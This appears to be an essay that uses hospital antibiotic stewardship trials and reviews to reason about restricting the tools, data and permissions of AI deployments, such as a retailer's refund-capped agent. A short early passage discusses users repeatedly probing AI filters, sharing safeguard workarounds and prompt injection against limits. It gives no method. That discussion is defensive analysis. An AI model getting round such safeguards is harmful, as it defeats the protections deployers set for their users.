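The comparison between an infection and a job is the most useful one, because in both cases someone has to choose before knowing exactly what is needed. Stewardship lets some patients start on broad-spectrum drugs. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as limiting unnecessary broad-spectrum treatment while keeping timely escalation for patients who need it. A narrow AI deployment likewise needs a quick way to get more access when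 the job turns out to be bigger than expected.

The analogy fits the prescriber less well. On a ward, a doctor decides on every change of treatment. An AI agent chooses its own next step, so although it corresponds to the drug, it also does part of the prescriber's job. Hospital trials can indicate how people respond to restrictions, but not how an agent does.

### A model does not wear out

Narrow prescribing benefits hospitals partly by slowing antibiotic resistance. A model doesn't lose its effect with use, so a retailer that narrows its chatbot gains nothing equivalent, and any estimate of benefit taken from hospitals has to be lowered. The retailer has to justify the restriction entirely by the errors, leaks and abuse it prevents.

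The correction removes only the benefit to future patients, because AI has no equivalent of antibiotic resistance. In a trial reviewed in *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?*, prompts on the ordering screen and related measures cut extended-spectrum treatment for pneumonia by 28.4%. This figure measures how much doctors changed their choices, so it needs no correction. Side effects in the treated patient also carry over, as a rough counterpart to AI accidents.

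When people find a way around a model's safeguards and share it, the effect is a little like antibiotic resistance. This weakens the safeguard, but the developer can often repair it much faster than anyone can bring a new antibiotic to market. Published weights are again the exception, since the developer can't repair copies that other people hold.

### Some users are adversaries

A doctor who evades a stewardship rule is nearly always trying to help a patient. Some people who try to evade an AI restriction want to do harm, and they can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 100 gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and a supplier can close the account before the hundredth, but attackers also learn from their failures and swap methods.

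Hospital compliance rates are therefore too optimistic as a guide to misuse. They are a more reasonable guide to how ordinary staff will behave, since staff, much like doctors, are busy and want to finish the job. The rates may help predict whether employees will accept a limit, but not whether the limit will withstand prompt injection.

A restriction that works can also be more valuable when there are adversaries. Stopping one capable attacker might prevent a very large harm, while moving one patient from meropenem to ceftriaxone usually prevents a small expected harm. We can't estimate the harm from misuse using hospital data, so an estimate for misuse needs separate evidence on how often the limits fail and how much harm each failure causes.

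### Software can enforce and record more

Hospital results probably understate how well limits on an AI model's tools, data and permissions can hold, because stewardship teams can't review every prescription. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2021) reported in *Improving Efficiency of Antimicrobial Stewardship Reviews Using Artificial Intelligence Modelling* that staff shortages at Singapore General Hospital restricted audits to about 30% of the antibiotics prescribed. Reviewers had to examine ten cases to find two inappropriate ones. The retailer's software, by contrast, can check every refund against the cap before the money is sent, and record each request.

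The advantage is smaller for subjects, because a classifier has to judge what a piece of text means and will sometimes be wrong. It also shrinks when people have to read the logs. A company with a million recorded actions has the same staffing problem as the Singapore team and may, like that team, end up exploring a predictive model to pick out the cases most worth reviewing. *Why LLMs demand a rethink of healthcare AI governance*, a 2025 opinion article in Chief Healthcare Executive, argues that periodic committee reviews are no longer adequate for language models and calls for real-time oversight.

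Tighter enforcement can make a restriction more harmful as well as more effective. A pharmacist who is unsure about an order for meropenem can ring the doctor, hear something that wasn't in the notes, and release the drug. A permission check allows no such discretion unless somebody builds it in. If the retailer's cap is £50 and a customer is owed £60, the software will block the refund, however good the claim, until someone with the authority to do so approves it.

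## How much hospital programmes change prescribing

Stewardship programmes change what doctors prescribe, but much prescribing stays the same. The broadest evidence is a 2017 Cochrane review of 221 studies of attempts to improve antibiotic prescribing for hospital inpatients. Fifty-eight were randomised controlled trials. The other 163 used designs that give weaker evidence of cause and effect, such as comparing a hospital's prescribing before and after a new rule. Most of the studies took place in North America or Europe, and the search ended in January 2015. The most useful evidence since then comes from INSPIRE, a set of four very large American trials that come close to testing a narrow default.

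### The Cochrane review

The review's main measure was the share of patients whose treatment followed the hospital's antibiotic policy. Across 29 randomised trials with 23,394 patients, this share was 43% without a programme and 58% with one, a difference of 15 percentage points. About one patient in seven was therefore treated according to the policy because of the programme. Most programmes in these trials relied on enablement, such as advice or education. In a separate analysis, which covered 14 trials with 3,318 patients, programmes shortened treatment by 1.95 days from an average of 11.0 days, or about 18%. Cochrane rates the evidence for both results as high-certainty.

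On these averages, 57 out of 100 patients would receive treatment outside the policy without a programme and 42 would with one, so the programme corrects 15 of the 57 cases, or about 26%. There are probably good reasons to treat some of the remaining 42 patients differently, since no policy can anticipate every allergy or complication. But earlier studies found that hospital doctors prescribed improperly in about half of cases, so justified exceptions are unlikely to account for all 42. If office staff respond to guidance on AI much as doctors responded to these programmes, an organisation that only advises them might correct about a quarter of the uses it wants to change.

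Cochrane judged 62% of the randomised trials to be at high risk of bias, meaning that the way researchers ran or reported them could have distorted the results. For example, a doctor who treats patients in both groups may apply the programme's lessons to all of them, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. The main results were similar when the reviewers counted only the trials at low risk, so bias probably doesn't explain the improvement.

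The size of the effect also varied a great deal from trial to trial, although the results consistently favoured the programmes. The 95% confidence interval for the average improvement across these trials is 14 to 16 percentage points, but the improvement at a particular hospital could fall outside that range, because the programmes, patients and starting points all differed. A hospital can therefore be fairly confident that a programme will help, but much less confident about how much.

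Prescribing also improved in the non-randomised studies, where 70% of the programmes covered a whole hospital, compared with only 31% in the randomised trials. This eases the worry that the trial results reflect small projects run by enthusiasts.

The reviewers then looked for features associated with larger effects in 29 randomised trials and 91 interrupted time series, which track prescribing at regular intervals to see whether it shifts when a programme begins. Restriction and enablement were each associated with a larger effect, and restriction worked better when the hospital combined it with enablement. For instance, a hospital that requires approval for meropenem might also advise the doctor on which narrower drug would suit the patient. Only 13 of the 29 time series that involved restriction also included enablement.

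Feedback was associated with still larger effects, but only 4 of 23 randomised trials and 20 of 43 time series of enablement included it. Cochrane is less certain about feedback than about the benefit of adding enablement to restriction. Both findings come from comparing different studies, and hospitals that offered more help may also have had more staff or stronger leadership.

### A newer synthesis

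Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding antibiotic prescribing in the inpatient setting*, found a smaller effect than the Cochrane review did. Their synthesis includes 59 studies published up to July 2025, but many examined why doctors prescribe as they do and didn't test a programme. In the 14 studies behind the main result, programmes raised the share of prescriptions that followed guidelines by 21% in relative terms (ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.42). The equivalent ratio in the Cochrane review is 58/43, or 1.35. With the newer ratio, a hospital that started at 43% would reach about 52% instead of 58%.

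The newer evidence is also weaker. Ma and colleagues included only one randomised trial. That trial and 22 of the 38 non-randomised quantitative studies had a high risk of bias. A statistical test suggested that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, which would make the average too high. An estimated 97.3% of the variation between results (I²) reflected real differences rather than chance.

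Programmes had no statistically clear effect in high-income countries, where the ratio was 1.12, or in studies after 2010. Ma and colleagues suggest that hospitals with mature programmes have less room to improve and that resistance has become harder to manage. The first explanation is plausible, but the INSPIRE trials found large reductions in American hospitals that already had stewardship programmes, which suggests that such hospitals can still improve substantially.

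The synthesis scored each technique by dividing the number of studies in which a programme using it at least partly succeeded by the number in which the programme failed. Feedback scored highest, at 3.5, which across nine studies means seven successes and two failures. Prompts and advice from a credible source each scored 2. The score does not reflect how large each success was, and programmes used nearly three techniques on average, so feedback may not explain all of the success. Programmes that used more techniques were not more likely to succeed. The finding on feedback agrees with the Cochrane review, although the two reviews may share some studies.

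### How the INSPIRE prompt worked

The INSPIRE trials tested software that advised doctors as they ordered an antibiotic. They included about 580,000 patients in hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital company in the United States. Paiva and colleagues put computerised decision support in a third category, structural measures, but note that most of these work by enablement. The INSPIRE prompt worked this way because it recommended a narrower-spectrum drug and let the doctor refuse.

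Suppose a doctor admits a patient with pneumonia and orders cefepime, an extended-spectrum drug that covers *Pseudomonas*. As Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) describe in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, the process then went as follows:

1. The doctor entered the reason for the order, which the system required for every antibiotic.
2. If the patient was outside intensive care and had arrived within the past 72 hours, the software estimated the risk of infection with the bacteria that the chosen drug was meant to cover. For cefepime that was *Pseudomonas*, and for vancomycin it was a resistant staphylococcus, MRSA.
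3. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard-spectrum drug. One click replaced the order with ceftriaxone.
4. The doctor accepted the change or overrode the prompt and continued with cefepime.

If the estimated risk was 10% or higher, the order went through without a prompt.

The estimates came from decision trees built from the records of 199,903 earlier pneumonia patients. A decision tree repeatedly splits patients into groups by whichever factor best separates high risk from low, such as a previous resistant infection, until each group has its own estimated risk. The researchers included more than 50 variables, such as age, other illnesses, recent antibiotics and how often resistant bacteria turned up at that hospital. They gave doctors the absolute risk because relative risks can sound alarming. If the usual risk of a resistant infection is 1%, a patient with twice that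 risk still has only a 2% risk.

A panel of experts recommended the 10% threshold. The software classed more than 96% of pneumonia patients as low-risk, and fewer than 2% of those patients later had a culture that grew resistant bacteria. Before the trial, about half of all the pneumonia patients had received an extended-spectrum drug. The prompt therefore made the narrower drug, ceftriaxone, the default for nearly every patient, although Baghdadi and colleagues would still class it as broad.

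### Why the trials randomised hospitals

INSPIRE used a cluster design, randomly assigning whole hospitals rather than individual patients to the prompts or to routine stewardship. If doctors had seen prompts for only some of their patients, they would probably have applied what they learned to the others, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups. The researchers first paired hospitals with similar patients and similar antibiotic use, then randomised within each pair. Hospitals that shared a stewardship programme counted as one unit.

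Hospitals in the routine group already had prescribing guidelines and gave doctors feedback on narrowing treatment once laboratory results arrived. Besides the prompts, hospitals in the other group received monthly coaching calls, education about local resistance and reports on their prescribing. The trials therefore measured what the new programme added to ordinary stewardship, a harder test than comparing it with no programme.

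### Results of the four trials

The pneumonia trial ran alongside a second trial in the same 59 hospitals, which the team reported in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024). A later pair of trials, in 92 hospitals, appeared as *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection* and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection*. All four trials counted days of extended-spectrum therapy during the first three days in hospital. They counted each drug separately, so a patient who received two such drugs on all three days contributed six days of therapy.

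| Infection | Prompt hospitals, before and after | Routine hospitals, before and after | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 613.9 to 428.5 | 633.0 to 615.2 | 28.4% (22.2% to 34.1%) |
| Urinary | 392.2 to 326.0 | 431.1 to 446.0 | 17.4% (11.2% to 23.2%) |
| Skin and soft tissue | 496.2 to 359.1 | 511.5 to 488.7 | 27.5% (21.2% to 33.3%) |
| Abdominal | 518.9 to 349.6 | 519.4 to 499.6 | 35% (29% to 40%) |

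*Days of extended-spectrum therapy per 1,000 patient-days, first three days in hospital.*

The last column compares the change in the prompt hospitals with the change in the routine hospitals over the same period. For pneumonia, use in the prompt hospitals fell from 613.9 to 428.5, or 0.698 of its earlier level. Use in the routine hospitals fell from 633.0 to 615.2, or 0.972 of its earlier level. Dividing 0.698 by 0.972 gives 0.718, a reduction of about 28%. The trial's statistical model, which also allowed for differences between hospitals, gave a reduction of 28.4%. The comparison matters because prescribing can change for other reasons, and new pneumonia guidelines that favoured standard-spectrum drugs came out during the trial.

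These are large effects for a voluntary measure, and none of the trials found a clear increase in intensive care transfers or the length of hospital stays. Still, the share of pneumonia patients in the prompt hospitals who received any extended-spectrum drug fell only from 50.0% to 38.1%, even though the software classed nearly all of them as low-risk. The smaller effect for urinary infections may partly reflect real uncertainty, since resistant bacteria were more common in those infections.

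Doctors usually overrode the prompt. In the pneumonia trial, they switched to a standard-spectrum drug for 591 of the 4,718 patients for whom they saw it, or 12.5%. The rate was 10.3% for urinary infections and 12.2% for abdominal infections. Most of the reduction came from doctors who chose a standard-spectrum drug in the first place. Doctors in the prompt hospitals initially chose an extended-spectrum drug for 26.1% of pneumonia patients, compared with 35.5% in the routine hospitals. That is a gap of 9.4 percentage points, whereas the 591 switches amount to 2.6% of the pneumonia patients in the prompt hospitals. Shruti Gohil, who led the trials, said in CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship prompt linked to improved antibiotic prescribing in 2 trials* that as a result "the prompt had to fire less".

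No hospital received the prompt alone, so it is hard to tell how much of this change in habits came from the prompt and how much from the education and feedback. Gohil and colleagues reasonably attribute most of it to the prompt, because prescribing had changed within three months and education usually takes longer. A company testing a similar warning for its AI tools should still measure what employees ask for over time, since a count of accepted warnings could miss most of the effect.

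Doctors could avoid the prompt by entering a different reason for the antibiotic. The researchers selected patients by their diagnosis at discharge so that this couldn't make the programme look better. In the pneumonia trial, doctors entered pneumonia as the reason for about 80% of these patients in both groups, which suggests that avoiding the prompt this way was uncommon.

The results may not carry over to every hospital. The hospitals in the trials all belonged to one company, used the same records system and had agreed to take part. The trials also left out patients who were critically ill from the start. In a commentary quoted by NIH Collaboratory's *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025), Joshua Brown of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wrote that the next big question was how well the programme would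 scale.

The effect extended to patients with cancer, for whom doctors might have been especially reluctant to prescribe narrowly because weakened immunity can make an infection harder to recognise. Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data for 36,861 of these patients in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*. Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics fell by 17% to 27%, depending on the infection.

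### Starting narrow or narrowing later

The prompts appeared only for orders doctors placed in the first three days. In 2025 the team followed up the 413,901 patients who stayed longer. According to CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*, extended-spectrum antibiotic use after the third day was lower than under routine stewardship, by 22% for pneumonia, 11% for urinary infections, and 23% for both skin and abdominal infections. The confidence intervals for these reductions, given in ContagionLive's *Guidance on Initial Antibiotic Influences Subsequent Prescribing* (2025), all exclude zero.

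The researchers calculated that 65% to 84% of the early reduction lasted through the rest of the stay. For pneumonia, the reduction was 28.4% early in the stay and 22% later, so a little over three quarters of it lasted. They attribute the lasting effect to doctors' tendency to continue the initial treatment. Between 79% and 94% of extended-spectrum treatment began in the first three days, but those days accounted for only 38% to 44% of all antibiotic doses, so most of the doses that a first choice affects come later.

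This is a good argument for starting narrow and not relying on de-escalation, which reached only about half of patients within five days in the study by Baghdadi and colleagues. A slide by Gohil (2024) summarises the narrow-first approach as "Start Narrow" and "Broaden if Needed". *INSPIRE Sees Sustained Reductions in Use of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (NIH Collaboratory, 2025) quotes the team's conclusion that hospitals should invest in the initial choice and not focus mainly on narrowing treatment later.

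The trials support adding help with the first choice of antibiotic, but not dropping the later review. Hospitals in both groups continued to give feedback on narrowing treatment, so the trials didn't test starting narrow without it. Starting narrow also doesn't remove the need to broaden treatment later. In the prompt hospitals, 10.8% of pneumonia patients later needed a broader drug, similar to the 11.9% in routine hospitals.

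An organisation that plans to give an AI agent wide access and trim it later may have the same problem. Once the retailer's agent can read the whole customer database, someone has to notice that it doesn't need that access and remove it. If the agent starts with one customer's orders, a missing permission soon becomes obvious because the agent can't finish the job. The hospital data can't show that companies behave this way, but the incentives look similar.

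### Prior approval compared with audit and feedback

Prior approval affects the first dose, while audit and feedback affects later ones, so a hospital with enough staff has good reason to use both.

It is harder to say whether restriction or enablement works better if a hospital can afford only one. The Cochrane review mainly compared having a programme with having none, so its averages don't rank the two methods. Paiva and colleagues go too far in crediting both methods with the 15-point improvement and the 1.95 fewer days of treatment, because the trials behind the 15-point figure mostly tested enablement.

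The evidence for restriction comes largely from interrupted time series, which are easier to misread. For example, if a hospital introduces prior approval during an outbreak, antibiotic use may fall afterwards because the outbreak has ended. Several studies also raised concerns that restriction delays treatment and creates mistrust between specialists and ward doctors, effects that average prescribing figures don't measure.

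INSPIRE provides some indirect evidence. Hospitals in the routine group were already using audit and feedback, and the prompt programme reduced extended-spectrum antibiotic use much more than they did. Like prior approval, the prompt gave advice before the doctor placed the order, but nobody had to wait for a specialist. Gohil and colleagues point out that it could reach doctors in emergency departments and on wards at any hour, which a hospital with few specialists would struggle to match. A hospital can therefore get one of the main benefits of prior approval, advice before the first dose, without requiring permission.

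No group of hospitals in INSPIRE tested compulsory approval, so the results don't show whether it would have reduced use further. Neither the trials nor the two reviews settle how prior approval compares with audit and feedback. Settling that would take a study in which similar wards used one method or the other over the same period.

### A default with an override

The best trials tested a narrow default that doctors could override, not a ban. The override was allowed partly because the software lacked some of the information that doctors had. Its estimates relied on HCA's own records, so a patient who had caught a resistant infection at another company's hospital might look low-risk. In the abdominal trial, Gohil and colleagues trained doctors to consider such outside information, which they could not have acted on under a ban.

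The prompt may also have made it easier for doctors to accept a risk. The doctor in the AMA Journal of Ethics case refused a narrower drug because they would be responsible for a bad outcome. In the INSPIRE hospitals, the patient's record included the low risk estimate, and the researchers suggest that this eased doctors' legal worries by documenting what they knew when they prescribed. A simple prohibition does not give doctors this kind of explanation for their choice.

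The reductions of 17% to 35% are therefore estimates of what a well-informed default can achieve when the people using it mostly mean well. The closest AI equivalent would be a staff assistant that starts with few tools and, when an employee wants another, explains why most jobs don't need it before letting them add it. These trials provide little evidence about how well the retailer's fixed £50 refund cap would work, because the cap is a restriction rather than a default. They provide even less evidence about misuse, because a person who wanted to cause harm would override the default.

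## Whether narrower prescribing reduces harm to patients

Days of extended-spectrum therapy measure how doctors prescribe. Patients benefit only if a change in prescribing leads to fewer deaths, side effects or resistant infections, or to shorter hospital stays, and the evidence on these outcomes is much weaker. For example, CIDRAP's *Antibiotic stewardship programs linked to reduced antibiotic prescribing, consumption worldwide* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies, with more than 1.7 million patients, that linked stewardship to a 28% fall in antibiotic consumption, but that figure doesn't show whether any patient was better off.

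### Deaths and length of stay

The Cochrane reviewers pooled 28 randomised trials that recorded deaths, covering 15,827 patients. Of these patients, 11% died both with and without a programme. The 95% confidence interval runs from one fewer death per 100 patients with a programme to no difference, so the programmes probably didn't increase deaths on average, but they didn't clearly reduce them either.

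An average like this could hide harm to a few patients if others benefited. It is also better evidence about advice than about bans, because most programmes in the review's prescribing trials left the decision to the doctor. The reviewers concluded that further trials comparing stewardship with no stewardship were unlikely to change their findings, but they asked for more research on the unintended consequences of restriction.

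Patients in hospitals with a programme went home 1.12 days earlier on average (95% interval 0.7 to 1.54 days), across 15 trials with 3,834 patients. Cochrane rates the evidence on both deaths and length of stay as moderate-certainty. The shorter stay matters for the comparison with AI because it helps the patient being treated and doesn't depend on slowing resistance.

### Infections and resistant bacteria

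The results for *C. difficile* and resistant bacteria are far less certain. Baur, Gladstone and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation*, pooled 32 studies from 20 countries, covering about nine million patient-days. They counted infections and also colonisation, in which a patient carries the bacterium without being ill. Their results look better than Cochrane's for resistant bacteria and worse for *C. difficile*:

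| Outcome | Cochrane: median change (middle half of studies) | Baur and colleagues: pooled change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| *C. difficile* infection | −48.6% (−80.7% to −19.2%) | −32% (−47% to −12%) |
| Resistant Gram-negative bacteria | −12.9% (−35.3% to +25.2%) | −51% (−65% to −32%), multidrug-resistant only |
| Resistant Gram-positive bacteria | −19.3% (−50.1% to +23.1%) | −37% (−55% to −12%), MRSA only |

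The ranges in the Cochrane column are interquartile ranges, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a quarter of the 11 studies of resistant Gram-negative bacteria found an increase of about 25% or more. But the *C. difficile* results, from seven studies, are mostly in one direction. Cochrane rates all three as very low-certainty and concludes that the results vary too much to give a reliable estimate.

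Resistant bacteria spread between patients, so researchers have to compare whole wards or hospitals. This leaves them with few units and often very small counts. In the data Baur and colleagues collected, a Czech hospital recorded one case of MRSA before its programme and 15 afterwards. Patients also arrive already carrying resistant bacteria from elsewhere, which prescribing rules on the ward cannot prevent.

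Hospitals also tend to introduce other infection-control measures alongside stewardship, and better hand hygiene probably accounts for some of the benefit credited to stewardship. In a French hospital, one count of MRSA fell from 123 to 26, but the hospital had introduced hand hygiene and isolation measures along with its antibiotic rules. Across the studies that Baur and colleagues pooled, resistance fell by 66% where the programme came with better hand hygiene and by 17% where it didn't.

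Delays make it even harder to attribute changes in resistance to changes in prescribing. *Squeezing the antibiotic balloon* (Peterson, 2005) describes modelling in which resistance emerges once use of a drug passes a certain level, and reversing it may require cutting use by half or more. If that is right, a hospital could modestly reduce its use of a drug and see no change in resistance for years, or ever.

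Baur and colleagues' results differed greatly by study design. Resistance fell by 34% in simple before-and-after studies but was 20% higher in the six interrupted time series, with an interval from 3% lower to 50% higher. Six studies are too few to show that stewardship fails. However, there was no clear benefit in the interrupted time series, which are better able to separate a programme's effect from an existing trend, so the headline reductions are probably too large.

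Health authorities still act on this evidence because waiting also carries risks. The guideline *South African Society of Clinical Microbiology Clostridioides difficile infection* strongly recommends restricting certain drugs to reduce *C. difficile* infection, although it grades the evidence as low to moderate in quality.

### England's fall in *C. difficile*

The most persuasive evidence that a restriction prevented infections comes from England, where *C. difficile* infections fell by roughly 80% after 2006. In 2007 the government told hospitals and family doctors to use less of several antibiotics, including cephalosporins and fluoroquinolones, a broad-spectrum family that includes ciprofloxacin. It also told hospitals to improve cleaning and isolation. Use of both drug families fell almost exactly in step with infections, so it was impossible to tell from national figures which measure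 had worked.

In *Effects of control interventions on Clostridium difficile infection in England*, Dingle, Didelot and colleagues (2017) sequenced the genomes of 4,045 samples of the bacterium to distinguish between the explanations. Fluoroquinolones kill many of the gut bacteria that compete with *C. difficile*, which gives resistant strains room to grow, but the drugs still hold back susceptible strains. If cutting fluoroquinolone use was what reduced infections, those caused by resistant strains should have fallen much faster than those caused by susceptible ones.

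This happened in Oxfordshire, where the researchers had the most complete data. Resistant strains caused about 67% of infections in September 2006 and about 3% in February 2013. Their incidence roughly halved each year, while the incidence of susceptible strains stayed the same. Data from Leeds showed a similar pattern over a shorter period.

The rival explanations fit this pattern poorly:

- Better cleaning and isolation should have reduced the spread of both kinds of strain. The researchers used near-identical genomes to identify infections that had probably passed from one patient to another. These fell sharply for resistant strains and showed no clear change for susceptible ones.
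- Cutting cephalosporins should also have affected both kinds, because all *C. difficile* resists most cephalosporins.
- One notorious strain, ribotype 027, might have died out for reasons of its own. But resistant infections also declined in three other genetic types.

Some doubt remains because the main data come from one region of about 600,000 people, and the researchers compared prescribing with infections across populations without linking each patient's drugs to that patient's illness. Similar tests elsewhere are scarce. In *Impact of Reduced Fluoroquinolone Use on Clostridioides difficile Infections*, Redmond, Silva and colleagues (2019) note that few studies of fluoroquinolone restriction have looked at its effect on *C. difficile* strains. The American veterans' hospital they studied had also changed its cleaning.

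Total antibiotic prescribing in England did not fall over the period, and outside hospitals it rose by 4.4% a year. The gain came from using less of a particular high-risk drug, and was limited to the infections that drug encouraged. A limit on an AI deployment should similarly prevent only the harm that depends on what the deployer has removed.

### When resistance moves to another drug

A restriction can also make another problem worse. The best-known example comes from a 500-bed hospital in Queens, New York, which had been fighting an outbreak of resistant *Klebsiella* since 1990. The outbreak kept growing even though the hospital already required approval for the newer cephalosporins. By 1995, the resistant form made up 19.6% of the *Klebsiella* its laboratory found.

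In 1996 the hospital extended the approval rule to almost every cephalosporin. Rahal, Urban and colleagues (1998) compared that year with the one before:

| Measure | Change from 1995 to 1996 |
|---|---|
| Cephalosporin use | −80.1% |
| Resistant *Klebsiella*, whole hospital | −44.0% |
| Resistant *Klebsiella*, intensive care | −70.9% |
| Imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* | +68.7% |

Imipenem is closely related to meropenem and just as broad. *Antibiotic controls* (Muder, 1999) reports that the hospital's use of imipenem rose by 141%, from 197 to 474 grams a month, even though it also required approval. The specialists who reviewed requests for restricted drugs evidently approved much more imipenem once cephalosporins were harder to get.

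Rahal and colleagues thought the exchange was worthwhile. They concluded that the hospital had fewer bacteria resistant to many drugs than a year earlier, because other antibiotics still worked against all but one of the imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* samples. In an editorial published with the study, J. P. Burke compared the result to squeezing a balloon, where "constraining one end causes the other end to bulge". He worried that the hospital had exchanged one resistance problem for another and gained less than it appeared from the *Klebsiella* figures.

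We can't tell from the data who was right. As Muder points out, the study didn't report how many patients became ill or died from either bacterium. It covered one hospital for a year before and a year after the change, with no comparison group. The link between imipenem and the resistant *Pseudomonas* is also uncertain, because fluoroquinolones can make *Pseudomonas* pump out both kinds of drug. Peterson thinks fluoroquinolone overuse is the most likely cause of this kind of resistance generally, and Muder would have liked to know how much ciprofloxacin the hospital was using.

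Restriction doesn't always cause displacement. The review *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* describes a 1997 study by White and colleagues of a county teaching hospital that began requiring prior approval for restricted antibiotics. The share of *Pseudomonas* in intensive care that imipenem could treat rose from 65% to 83%, with no change in deaths or length of stay.

It is hard to say which of the two hospitals is more typical, because most researchers haven't checked. Chatzopoulou and Reynolds (2020), in *Role of antimicrobial restrictions in bacterial resistance control*, found 29 studies of how restrictions affected resistance. None was randomised, and 20 were simple before-and-after comparisons. Many teams either didn't measure resistance to the substitute drugs or didn't name the substitutes. Of the four studies that restricted only fluoroquinolones, one reported resistance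 to any of the replacements.

When hospitals restricted one antibiotic, teams that checked for other kinds of resistance sometimes found an increase. One American hospital replaced ceftriaxone, a cephalosporin, with the penicillin combination ampicillin-sulbactam. Gram-negative bacteria that break down cephalosporins became less common, but more of the hospital's *Klebsiella* became resistant to ampicillin-sulbactam, and MRSA increased too.

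Chatzopoulou and Reynolds still found some consistent results. Replacing broad cephalosporins with penicillin combinations was generally associated with lower cephalosporin resistance, and restricting fluoroquinolones looked promising. Restricting meropenem and imipenem in favour of ertapenem, a narrower related drug, did not bring the expected benefit. Some hospitals restrict the very drugs that others use as substitutes, which suggests that nobody has a well-tested theory of which substitutions are safe.

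A deployer that withdraws a tool should therefore watch for more mistakes with the tools that remain. If the retailer's agent can no longer issue refunds but can still send vouchers, mistaken refunds will stop, but the retailer may not notice that the agent is sending more vouchers by mistake.

### A drug that is too narrow

The MERINO trial tested whether doctors could avoid meropenem by using piperacillin/tazobactam, which is also broad but somewhat narrower. Harris, Tambyah and colleagues (2018, *Effect of Piperacillin-Tazobactam vs Meropenem on 30-Day Mortality*) enrolled patients in 26 hospitals in nine countries and randomly assigned each to one of the two drugs. All the patients had *E. coli* or *Klebsiella* in the blood that resisted ceftriaxone but tested as susceptible to both trial drugs in the hospital's laboratory.

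The researchers wanted to show that piperacillin/tazobactam was "noninferior" to meropenem, meaning that it would raise the death rate by no more than five percentage points, a margin they set in advance. In the trial, which stopped early, 23 of 187 patients on piperacillin/tazobactam died within 30 days (12.3%), compared with 7 of 191 on meropenem (3.7%). The difference of 8.6 points amounts to about one extra death for every 12 patients given the narrower drug.

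Chance may have made the groups somewhat unequal. Fewer of the piperacillin/tazobactam patients had infections that began in the urinary tract, which tend to be less dangerous, and more had weakened immunity. But these patients also scored as less severely ill on a standard scale and had waited less time for an effective antibiotic, 5.5 hours compared with 9.6.

*An Update on Recent Clinical Trial Data in Bloodstream Infection*, a review, reports a more serious criticism, which is that the test strips used in the trial are unreliable for piperacillin/tazobactam. When researchers retested stored samples with the reference method, many of the bacteria turned out not to be susceptible. *Pharmacodynamic evaluation of piperacillin/tazobactam versus meropenem*, a laboratory study, reports that the gap in deaths shrank once researchers excluded resistant samples, and it warns against applying the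 trial's result to urinary infections. Figures in NEJM Journal Watch give some support for that warning. When the infection began in the urinary tract, 6.9% of patients on piperacillin/tazobactam died, compared with 3.1% of those on meropenem. When it began elsewhere, 18.8% and 4.8% died.

So the narrower drug may be adequate when it actually works against the bacterium. The trial is still worrying for stewardship, because the doctors did what they were supposed to do: they waited for the results and chose a drug that the laboratory had reported would work. *Comparison of Ceftolozane–Tazobactam Versus Meropenem Regimens in Treating Bloodstream Infections* notes that American and European guidelines still recommend meropenem or a close relative for serious infections of this kind.

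MERINO is consistent with Cochrane's finding on deaths because the Cochrane average covers all sorts of patients, most of whom were not seriously ill with resistant bacteria in the blood. A policy can be safe for hospital patients overall and still endanger a small group that needs the broader drug.

### A drug that is too broad

Unnecessarily broad antibiotics may also harm patients. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens in Culture-Proven Sepsis*, studied 17,430 adults who arrived at 104 US hospitals with sepsis and whose bacteria were later identified in a laboratory. About two thirds received drugs aimed at resistant bacteria, but about a quarter had such bacteria.

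The researchers then compared deaths, adjusting for age, other illnesses, vital signs and many laboratory results. Patients whose first antibiotics missed at least one of their bacteria had 19% higher odds of dying than those whose antibiotics covered all of them. Among patients with full coverage, those on needlessly broad treatment had 22% higher odds of dying and 26% higher odds of a *C. difficile* infection than the rest.

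These results do not show that needlessly broad treatment is as dangerous as treatment that doesn't work against the infecting bacteria, because doctors give broad drugs to patients who look sicker, and sicker patients die more often. Before adjustment, the odds of death on needlessly broad treatment were 88% higher, so measured differences between the patients explained most of the gap. Unmeasured differences might explain the rest, as Rhee and colleagues acknowledge. They also found the link only in patients who were not in septic shock, among whom needlessly broad treatment was associated with 33% higher odds of death.

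*Precision antimicrobials*, a review, describes a study of 1,995 patients with pneumonia that has the same difficulty. In the study, 39.7% of patients received broad-spectrum drugs, though multidrug-resistant bacteria caused only 3% of cases. Broad-spectrum treatment was again associated with more deaths after adjustment, and 17.5% of patients who received it had side effects from the antibiotics.

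Broad prescribing nevertheless very likely causes some harm. Broad drugs encourage *C. difficile*, and vancomycin combined with piperacillin/tazobactam, a common pairing when Rhee and colleagues' patients were in hospital, can damage the kidneys. The size of the effect on deaths remains unclear. A large randomised trial could measure it, but only in patients for whom doctors were willing to start with either a broad or a narrow drug.

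### How sure the diagnosis is

The best choice for a patient depends on how likely the narrow drug is to fail and how bad that failure would be. Let *p* be the chance that the patient has a bacterium only the broad drug covers, *L* the harm if the narrow drug misses it, and *B* the harm of giving the broad drug when it wasn't needed. The average harm is *pL* from starting with the narrow drug and (1 − *p*)*B* from starting with the broad one. The broad drug is better when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*).

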